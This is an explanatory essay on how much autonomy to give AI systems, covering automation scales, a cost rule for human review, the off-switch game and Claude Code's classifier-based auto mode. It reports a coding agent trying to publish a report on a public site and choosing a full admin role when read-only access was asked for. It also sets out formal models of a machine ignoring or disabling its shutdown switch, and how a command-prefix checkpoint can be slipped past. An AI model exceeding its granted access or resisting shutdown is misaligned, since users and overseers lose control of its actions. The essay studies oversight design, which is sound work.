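# How much autonomy to give AI systems, and who should decide

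## What an autonomy level is and how one could be set

An AI system's autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding at that moment. A chatbot that drafts an email and waits for its user to press "send" has little autonomy. The same chatbot has much more if it is given the password to the mail account and told to answer routine messages, even though the underlying model is unchanged. Whoever deploys an AI system has to set its autonomy level, which is a rule for which actions it may take alone, which a person must approve first, and which it may not take at all.

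Software companies, hospitals, taxi operators and armies all now need rules for how much autonomy to give AI systems. Rules that are too tight leave people clicking through thousands of harmless requests or doing work that a machine could do better, while rules that are too loose let through errors that nobody notices until later. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they built remotely controlled machines for undersea work, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

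Most autonomy levels rely on some human oversight, meaning that a person monitors the system and can stop, correct or override it. (European Union law gives the term its own legal meaning.) A person "in the loop" must approve each action before it can happen. A person "on the loop" watches the system work and can step in, but actions go ahead unless that person intervenes.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

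*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. An AI agent is software that is built around one or more AI models and can act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, not an automatic result of greater capability. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

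They also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day unsupervised. An agent with a browser, a mail account and a database has more agency, but it has less autonomy if it stops to ask its user at every turn.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, instead describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance, and they point out that even "agent" still lacks a standard definition. One would measure autonomy in their sense by testing the system, and in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's sense by looking at how somebody has set it up. The method in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* fits Feng, McDonald and Zhang's definition. An assessor scores the orchestration code (the program that runs the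 agent) for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under, without running the agent, so the same model could score high in one program and low in another.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives every system two ratings. One, from C1 to C5, records what the system is technically able to do, and the other, from A1 to A5, records what the organisation authorises it to do. The scheme is modelled on the workplace, where an employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval. A system's capability limits how much it can be authorised to do. For example, a system that can reason well enough to advise but cannot carry out tasks rates C2 and can go no higher than A2, where it makes recommendations and people do the rest. Within that limit, the organisation chooses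 a level according to the possible impact of an action, how easily someone can undo it, and who will answer for it. Zheng and colleagues rate advanced coding agents at C4, but they expect most real applications to run at A1 to A3.

The ceiling doesn't quite fit ordinary automation. A thermostat has almost no capability in this sense, yet it runs unattended for years. Zheng and colleagues accept that an organisation may give a weaker system more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, so the narrowness of the task probably matters as much as the rating.

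A system's actual autonomy can also differ from the autonomy it is permitted. Suppose a company requires a clerk to approve every payment that its system proposes, and the clerk approves each one within a second, without reading it. The system is then choosing the payments, even though the company's rules leave that decision to a person. Or suppose the limit exists only in a policy document, while the software still has the bank password. Then nothing except the system's own behaviour keeps it within the limit.

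### Three scales

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one, and the person can ignore it. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6, where the person moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, the computer announces what it is about to do and leaves time to stop it. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for a report at level 9. At level 10 it also determines whether to act at all.

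A single scale of ten levels is easy to remember, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken it more seriously than he expected. But one number has to cover the whole job. An undersea arm that finds a bolt by itself and then waits for a command to turn it belongs at two levels at once. According to *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, systems that heavily automate choosing an action but barely automate carrying it out also have no unambiguous level, and even experts struggle to tell some levels apart. A single scale also implies that the person must lose whatever control the computer gains.

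In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single number with a separate level for each of four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A car's navigation app gathers traffic data and computes routes without help, suggests one of them, and leaves the steering to the driver. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

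*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the researchers made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, people did best when it handled the implementation. When it failed, those who had not been doing the implementation themselves were worse at recovering. So the level of automation that gives the best performance in normal operation may be the wrong one when human oversight is needed.

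A simulation with thirty participants is weak evidence about how people would perform in a power station or a hospital. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, Kaber, agree with him that models of this family may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what observers see in real life. They want research to move to the problems of real operating environments. The worry about idle supervisors originally came from those environments. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which automation had left operators with very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed how automating an industrial process may increase the problems with the human operator, whom designers typically leave to handle abnormal conditions. A person on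 the loop is in that position. The profile of four functions doesn't cover how well such a person will perform or what is at stake, so a system that sorts post and one that doses drugs could have the same profile.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define their levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request, to research the use of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. As a collaborator, the user divides a shared plan with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any moment. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can pause it, but no longer edits the work directly. An approver hears from the agent only before consequential actions. An observer watches and can do little beyond stopping the agent in an emergency. The model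 and its tools are the same at every level, so the differences in autonomy come from design.

The approver and the observer are roughly the person in the loop and the person on the loop, except that the approver sees only some of the actions. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish two ways of choosing which actions the approver sees. A checkpoint is a pause that comes at the same step every time, however sure the agent is. Escalation is a pause that the agent itself starts when it meets, for example, contradictory inputs or a case outside its remit. Handing a case to a person in this way is more generally called deferral. Checkpoints suit steps where the designer knows in advance that a person should look. Escalation saves far more human time, but it depends on the agent recognising its own limits, and an agent that is confidently wrong will not pause.

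The framework does not explain how to choose among the five roles. Zheng and colleagues object that it has no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or the real-world consequences of its errors. Safin and Balta add that the autonomy level determines whether a person must approve an action, but not whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. A caseworker can easily amend a draft note written by an agent, but the agent's owner may need a formal appeal to undo a final filing. A designer worried about a high level of autonomy can therefore remove some of the agent's tools instead of adding reviewers, an option that the user's role alone does not capture. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It works almost alone, but it can do little damage because it can only read outside sources and cannot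 alter any official record.

### When review pays

Choosing a level on the scale requires knowing how often the system errs, how bad its errors are and how good the reviewer is. Matching the level to these three things is called autonomy calibration, and it can be done partly with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a system takes one kind of action many times over. It errs with probability p, and an error that goes through does harm H, in dollars. A reviewer, who may be a person or another machine, can check each action beforehand. The reviewer stops a share r of the errors (the catch rate), and each review costs c. Without review, the expected loss per action is p × H. With review, a share 1 − r of the errors still gets through, so the expected loss is (1 − r) × p × H, plus c for the checking. The difference between the two gives the rule. Review pays if

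r × p × H > c

The cost c has to include both the reviewer's time and the losses from false blocks, in which a reviewer stops a harmless action, which delays work or causes some to be lost. If a check takes $1.50 of someone's time, and one check in a hundred ends in a false block that costs $50, then c is $2.

Suppose review costs $2 per action, as above, the AI makes an error in 1% of actions, and each error does $1,000 of harm. Without review, errors cost an average of $10 per action. A reviewer who catches 90% of them saves $9 per action, well above the $2 cost, while one who catches 10% saves only $1. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 20%, so a deployer who doesn't know how many errors the reviewer catches can't tell whether review is worth having, even if they know everything about the AI, the task and the stakes.

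The idea goes back at least to Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), whose *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gave a similar expected-value criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion depends on how often each one misses failures or raises false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones, and how likely a failure is in the first place.

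The formula simplifies in a few ways. It treats r as fixed, but people who must approve a long run of mostly harmless actions become less attentive (approval fatigue), and people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias). Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better system's errors, because they so rarely see it fail. Catch rates have been measured for coding agents, but in most settings r is a guess. H is also an average, so the formula treats a hundred errors that cost $1,000 each the same as a hundred errors of which one costs $100,000 and the rest nothing, though a small clinic might survive only the former. The rule also ignores who bears the losses. The deployer saves c by skipping the review, while H may fall on a stranger.

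Even if review fails the test because the reviewer is poor, the system should not necessarily act alone, because the test compares only those two options. The deployer can also withhold the task, either leaving it undone or leaving it with a person. Let B be the average benefit per action of giving the system the task rather than withholding it, before subtracting harm and review costs. Withholding is then worth zero. In the example, acting alone is worth B − $10 per action, and acting under review is worth B − $3 with the good reviewer and B − $11 with the poor one.

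| Benefit B per action | System acts alone | Good reviewer (r = 0.9) | Poor reviewer (r = 0.1) | Task withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | −$4 | +$3 | −$5 | $0 |
| $15 | +$5 | +$12 | +$4 | $0 |

With a benefit of $6 and only the poor reviewer available, review wastes money and letting the system act alone also loses money, so the task should be withheld. With a benefit of $15 and the same reviewer, the system should act alone. The catch rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot settle the choice by itself. ExxonMobil's procedure also leaves room for withholding a task. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person has full control, Zheng and colleagues would have the organisation redesign the application before deploying it.

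### What a clean record proves

All of this requires a value for p, and the obvious source is the system's track record, meaning its observed successes and failures on one kind of task. Often that record contains no failures. A deployer who has watched 300 cases without a failure may want to drop the review, which raises the question of how much those cases prove.

They do not prove that p is zero. If the system fails with probability p, independently each time, the chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to ask how large p could be before a clean run became surprising, with "surprising" set at a chance of 5%:

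(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n = 300, it is 1%. A system that failed once in a hundred cases would still complete 300 cases without a failure about one time in twenty.

After 300 cases without an error, the error probability could still be as high as 1%, the rate at which a good reviewer saved $9 for $2, so the deployer cannot rule out that dropping the review would be a mistake. With r = 0.9, H = $1,000 and c = $2, review costs more than it saves once p falls below about 0.22%, and it takes about 1,350 clean cases to bring the upper bound down to that level. If an error does $1 million of harm, it takes about 1.35 million. A clean record can therefore justify autonomy fairly quickly where errors do little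 harm, but where they do great harm, hardly anyone will collect enough cases, and the argument for autonomy has to rest on something besides the count. A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so even more cases are needed.

Even these figures are generous, since they hold only under conditions that real deployments often break.

- The cases must be independent. Three hundred near-copies of one request are closer to one case than to 300.
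- The system must stay the same version. After an update to the model, strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero.
- The new cases must be of the same kind as the old ones. Statisticians call a difference between the two distribution shift, and 300 simple cases leave the failure rate on hard ones unknown.
- Somebody must notice the failures. If half of them go unseen, the bound doubles to 6/n.

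The last condition is especially hard to meet when the record comes from a period of review. If the deployer counts only the errors that reached a customer, the record measures the system and its reviewer together, not how the system would do alone. The deployer has to count the errors the reviewer caught as failures, and needs some way to find the ones the reviewer missed.

Someone must still decide which errors to count, how much harm to tolerate and when the record is long enough. Feng, McDonald and Zhang write mainly for developers, who fix much of an agent's autonomy in its code and interface. They also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Zheng and colleagues say the organisation that uses the system should decide, and should allow no more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. EU law calls whoever builds the system or puts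 it on the market the provider and whoever uses it the deployer, and neither term covers the patient or pedestrian who would suffer the harm.

Three questions remain, and people in very different fields have had to answer them in practice. What level is right for a given system and task, once actual reviewers take the place of r in the formula? Can anyone work out that level from a track record or users' past decisions, or is there too little data where the stakes are highest? Who has the authority to set the level, and to change it when the maker, the user and the people at risk disagree?

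## The off-switch game: a formal model of when a machine should defer

The cost rule covers review from the deployer's side. It leaves open whether a machine whose job is to do what a person wants has any reason to let that person stop it. An old worry in AI safety is that it doesn't. A machine cannot achieve a goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which reduces the problem to a game between one robot and one person.

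The robot is considering an action that has some value U to the person. U may be negative. The person knows it, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's aim is to maximise the value to the person, whatever that turns out to be. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a say, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
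- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Waiting is a form of deferral, and it puts the person in the loop.

Suppose the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action whenever it would do them good and stop it whenever it would do them harm. Then waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. The robot gets both the good and the bad results if it acts, neither if it switches itself off, and only the good ones if it waits, because the person stops the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers expected value. Here the free information is the person's decision, which shows whether U is positive.

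The robot has a reason to wait for the person's decision only if it treats that decision as evidence about whether its action is good. If it assumed the person might press the switch at random, waiting would lead randomly to either acting or being switched off, and one of those two options would always be at least as good as waiting.

### A worked example

If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting yields 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 8 on average, because the judge stops every bad case.

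Now suppose the judge errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth 8 when the judge is right and −4 when the judge blocks the good action or allows the bad one, so its average value is 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. This beats acting only if e is below 1/3. The cost rule gives the same threshold if the only downside of review is that it blocks some good actions.

If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting now yields 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1e. The break-even error rate falls to about 2%, because a judge can add at most 0.2 by blocking bad actions but can lose up to 9.9 by blocking good ones.

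| Probability that the action is good | Robot acts | Defers to perfect judge | Defers to judge who errs 10% of the time | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |

A flat error rate is my simplification of the sort that textbooks make, and the original paper does something else.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, people err mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 5, the person wrongly stops the +10 action about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only about 2% of the time. Deferring is worth about 7.0 to the robot that is 80% sure and 8.7 to the one that is 99% sure, so the first should still defer and the second should still act.

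For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula for Δ, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on the action's value, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any probability distribution over beliefs and any pattern of human error.

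Real reviewers may fit neither pattern. There is evidence that people who review coding agents miss most of the dangerous commands, although under the formula these are the cases where reviewers are most reliable. If a reviewer approves everything, deferring is worth exactly 4 in the first example, the same as acting without asking, so the review protects nobody.

### Learning more and deferring less

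A machine that learns more about what its user wants therefore has less reason to defer. This is often desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge. In the extreme case, where the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake.

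But an overconfident machine makes the same calculation. Suppose the action is good 80% of the time, the robot estimates 99%, and the judge errs 10% of the time. The robot acts without asking because it expects to gain about 0.8 more than it would by deferring. Acting actually yields 4 on average, while deferring would yield 6.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making every machine as uncertain as possible. They imagine a designer who programs the robot without having met the customer. That designer partly sets the robot's level of autonomy, since the confidence built into the robot determines how often the customer gets a say.

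### When the machine's model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders and tries to infer from them what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model does better on average than one that obeys every order. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The more erratic the person's orders, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn.

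This changes if the model leaves out something the person cares about. A travel assistant might consider price and journey time but not noise. If its user keeps telling it to book a slower, more expensive train because it has a quiet carriage, the assistant will treat the orders as mistakes. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant features tended to obey more than necessary, but still ended up with the full advantage over blind obedience. So a designer who is unsure whether a consideration matters should include it.

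They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and counts how many its model would have led it to follow if each had been the first. With the right features and a suitable method of estimation, the count should include nearly all of them. If it doesn't, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did not hold back the others in the long run.

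Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a robot with a faulty model can pass the trial. Suppose its model treats two actions, one better than the other, as the same action. During the trial, the person always picks the better one, and the robot appears to predict every choice perfectly. Once the trial ends, the robot performs the worse one every time.

In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a sign error in its programming makes it read the −50 as +54, and it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which exceeds the gains from all the other cases. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates a higher payoff from ignoring it.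 If the robot is hard-coded to obey the command, the person can secure an average of +0.9, but the losses return if the robot can find a way around it.

The numbers are invented, so they prove that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common. I still think the underlying argument is strong.

The robot in the example is uncertain about the person's situation but not about its own reward function, so its uncertainty cannot correct an error in that function. People want a shutdown button for when the rest of the design has failed. Carey therefore favours a small module with verified code that can override the robot and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

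*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two reasons why even an uncertain AI might not defer. It might not value learning, because the theorem about free information holds for agents that maximise expected value but can fail under other decision rules. Or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences.

### When the person knows less than the machine

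In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

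| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to 7/4. So an assistant that has exactly the same interests as the user, working for a perfectly rational user, should sometimes act without asking.

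Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant by Garber and colleagues, the user learns the exact version number, and the assistant's best policy is then to ask less often. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect. But if it can report everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. In the file example, a user who knew the type of code would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. An approval request that shows a reviewer only part of what the system knows is therefore a poor test of whether review is worthwhile.

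Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other ways to learn what the person wants, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Their result also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the person, as Garber and colleagues note.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the game to many steps and add a penalty for asking. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can correct the agent only if it asks. They prove that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, an agent that gains by acting more autonomously cannot make the person worse off by doing so. A designer has to set the penalties so that those conditions hold. In a test on tasks with simulated software tools, the agent learned to ask at risky points and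 safety violations fell. However, a second language model played the human, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

### Authority and effort

The judge's error rate has so far been a fixed number, but in Athey, Bryan and Gans's *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, it depends on who has authority. In their economic model, an organisation gives a decision either to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's interests more closely, but the employee can learn more about the options if given a reason to make the effort. An organisation that wants this effort is more likely to leave the decision with the employee. It also invests less in the AI's reliability, and may even adopt a biased AI. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the work (2020) compares the danger of losing the employee's effort to people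 falling asleep at the wheel.

The effect could change whether the robot should defer in the off-switch game. Suppose a judge who studies each case errs 10% of the time, and one who has stopped doing so errs 40% of the time. For the robot that is 80% sure, deferring is worth 6.8 with the first judge and 3.2 with the second, while acting alone is worth 4. If handing more decisions to the machine makes the judge stop studying each case, a deployer who measured the error rate beforehand will overestimate the value of the remaining review.

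### What a deployer could test

A deployer can test several of these assumptions. It can slip cases with known answers into a reviewer's queue and count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, which would also show whether errors become rarer as the stakes rise. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 150 cases without a mistake to show that a reviewer errs less than 2% of the time, the break-even rate for the robot that is 99% sure. The deployer can also check whether about 99% of the actions the robot rates 99% likely to be good turn out well. To test the effect on effort, the deployer could randomly give some reviewers the final say and others only an advisory role, then compare how many errors each group catches.

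It is much harder to test whether the machine's model leaves out something that matters. A trial can reveal the gap only if it includes a case where the right decision depends on the missing consideration.

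## Coding agents: from asking before each action to automatic review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested reviewers with planted cases on a large scale before changing the default autonomy level of Claude Code, its coding agent. A coding agent edits a programmer's files and runs commands in the computer's shell, where a single command can run a test, delete a folder or alter a company's live database. Claude Code used to ask its user before nearly every such step. Since August 2026, on several subscription plans, a second AI model has reviewed the steps instead, unless the user or employer chooses otherwise.

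### Why asking each time stopped working

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents already in use, reports that Claude Code originally needed permission to run shell commands, edit files, and read files outside the folder where it started. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called these defaults "purposefully conservative" and conceded that they kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

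Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 in 100 commands if 99 were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes what the user is about to get, while a permission prompt shows one line of a job already under way. People also reject plans as a matter of taste, so the gap between the two rejection rates is only a rough sign of how closely they read.

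By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. About 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, so nobody was approving the agent's actions as the default required. A system that learned its permissions from these users' approvals would be learning partly from approvals given by reflex.

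Users tired of permission prompts already had a safer alternative in the sandbox, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated part of the computer. A sandbox limits the harm an error can do, so it needs no reviewer. But Anthropic found sandboxes laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### What auto mode allows, reviews and hands back

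Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option. It sorts the agent's actions into three groups. Reading and searching files always go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also always go ahead, on the reasoning that programmers use version control, which records every change and lets them reverse it. This safeguard protects only people who use version control and look at the changes. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action before it happens. The user's existing narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones.

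The classifier works in two steps. A quick yes-or-no screening errs on the side of blocking, and a slower step reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. The agent therefore can't influence the classifier with its explanations, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent is about to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or invented it.

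When Anthropic let the classifier also read the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and let the agent's own framing influence the decision more.

A dangerous action can still pass review if the user specifically asked for it. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project. The user can authorise one by asking to "force-push this branch", but not by asking to "clean up the repo". For a few actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address, even a specific request isn't enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

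When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This escalation doesn't depend on the agent recognising its own limits. Users and employers can also add fixed checkpoints, but these can fail. For example, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command if the agent writes an extra option between the two words.

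Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, when the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In both cases, the agent was trying to solve the user's problem in a way the user would have refused.

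### How much freedom users gave before the change

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared in February, while manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

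Anthropic's interpretation is that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But the extra interruptions are weak evidence that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some interrupted because they had received enough help to carry on alone. People who reach 750 sessions in a few months are also unusually heavy users, and may have been more permissive from the start.

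Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers these questions a form of oversight, but adds that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build agents on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, although harder tasks would seem to need more checking. This is probably partly because long tasks have more steps than anyone wants to approve. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the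 calls, and in manual checks it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Because they can't be undone, these calls may account for most of the average harm H in the cost rule.

### Do models get less autonomy than they can handle?

Anthropic concluded from the February study that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar view. All three companies earn money when people use AI more, so the evidence deserves a close look.

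Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have been catching up with what the existing models could already do, or bringing harder tasks, and the product was also improving. The user base changed so quickly that Anthropic couldn't separate these causes. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

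Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results, but this doesn't necessarily mean that staff were intervening too much in August. The agent may have improved, so that it needed less correction and users gave it more freedom as it became more reliable.

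The third comparison is with METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of task an AI model can complete. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the extreme turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would take and the Claude Code figure measures how long the agent runs. An agent may well do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, in which case there is no gap. A model that fails half of its tasks also shouldn't necessarily be left to do them unsupervised.

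To show that a model can handle more autonomy, Anthropic would have to compare errors and harm on similar tasks at different autonomy levels. The February study measured how much freedom people gave the agent. Given its results, users could have been too cautious, about right, or too lax in the sessions where they had turned off all checks.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

The August 2026 announcement comes closer to such a comparison. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran even if they did.

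The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but part of the fall could be because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful readers do. The late group would then do worse even if nobody's attention had declined.

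With p at 1% and H at $1,000, as in the earlier example, unreviewed errors cost an average of $10 per action. The table applies the cost rule to the measured catch rates. The last column shows how high that average cost would have to be for review to be worth $2 per action.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Saved per action | Expected loss at which a $2 review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in session | 17% | $1.70 | $11.80 |
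| Tester, average | 13.6% | $1.36 | $14.70 |
| Tester, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 | $40.00 |
| Classifier, same commands | 89% | $8.90 | $2.25 |

At these invented stakes, even the fresh tester costs more than the errors they prevent. The classifier costs far less than $2. Anthropic no longer charges subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for running it, and in an earlier test it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Even if each false block cost $50, that would add only 20 cents per harmless action, and the agent usually tries again.

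A deployer might want both the classifier and a human reviewer. In the study, the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having a tester check the commands it allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. At an expected loss of $10 per action, that saves about six cents. The saving reaches $2 when the expected loss is about $350, such as a 1% chance of $35,000 of damage. A reviewer who reads carefully would be worth having at a much lower expected loss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers are using).

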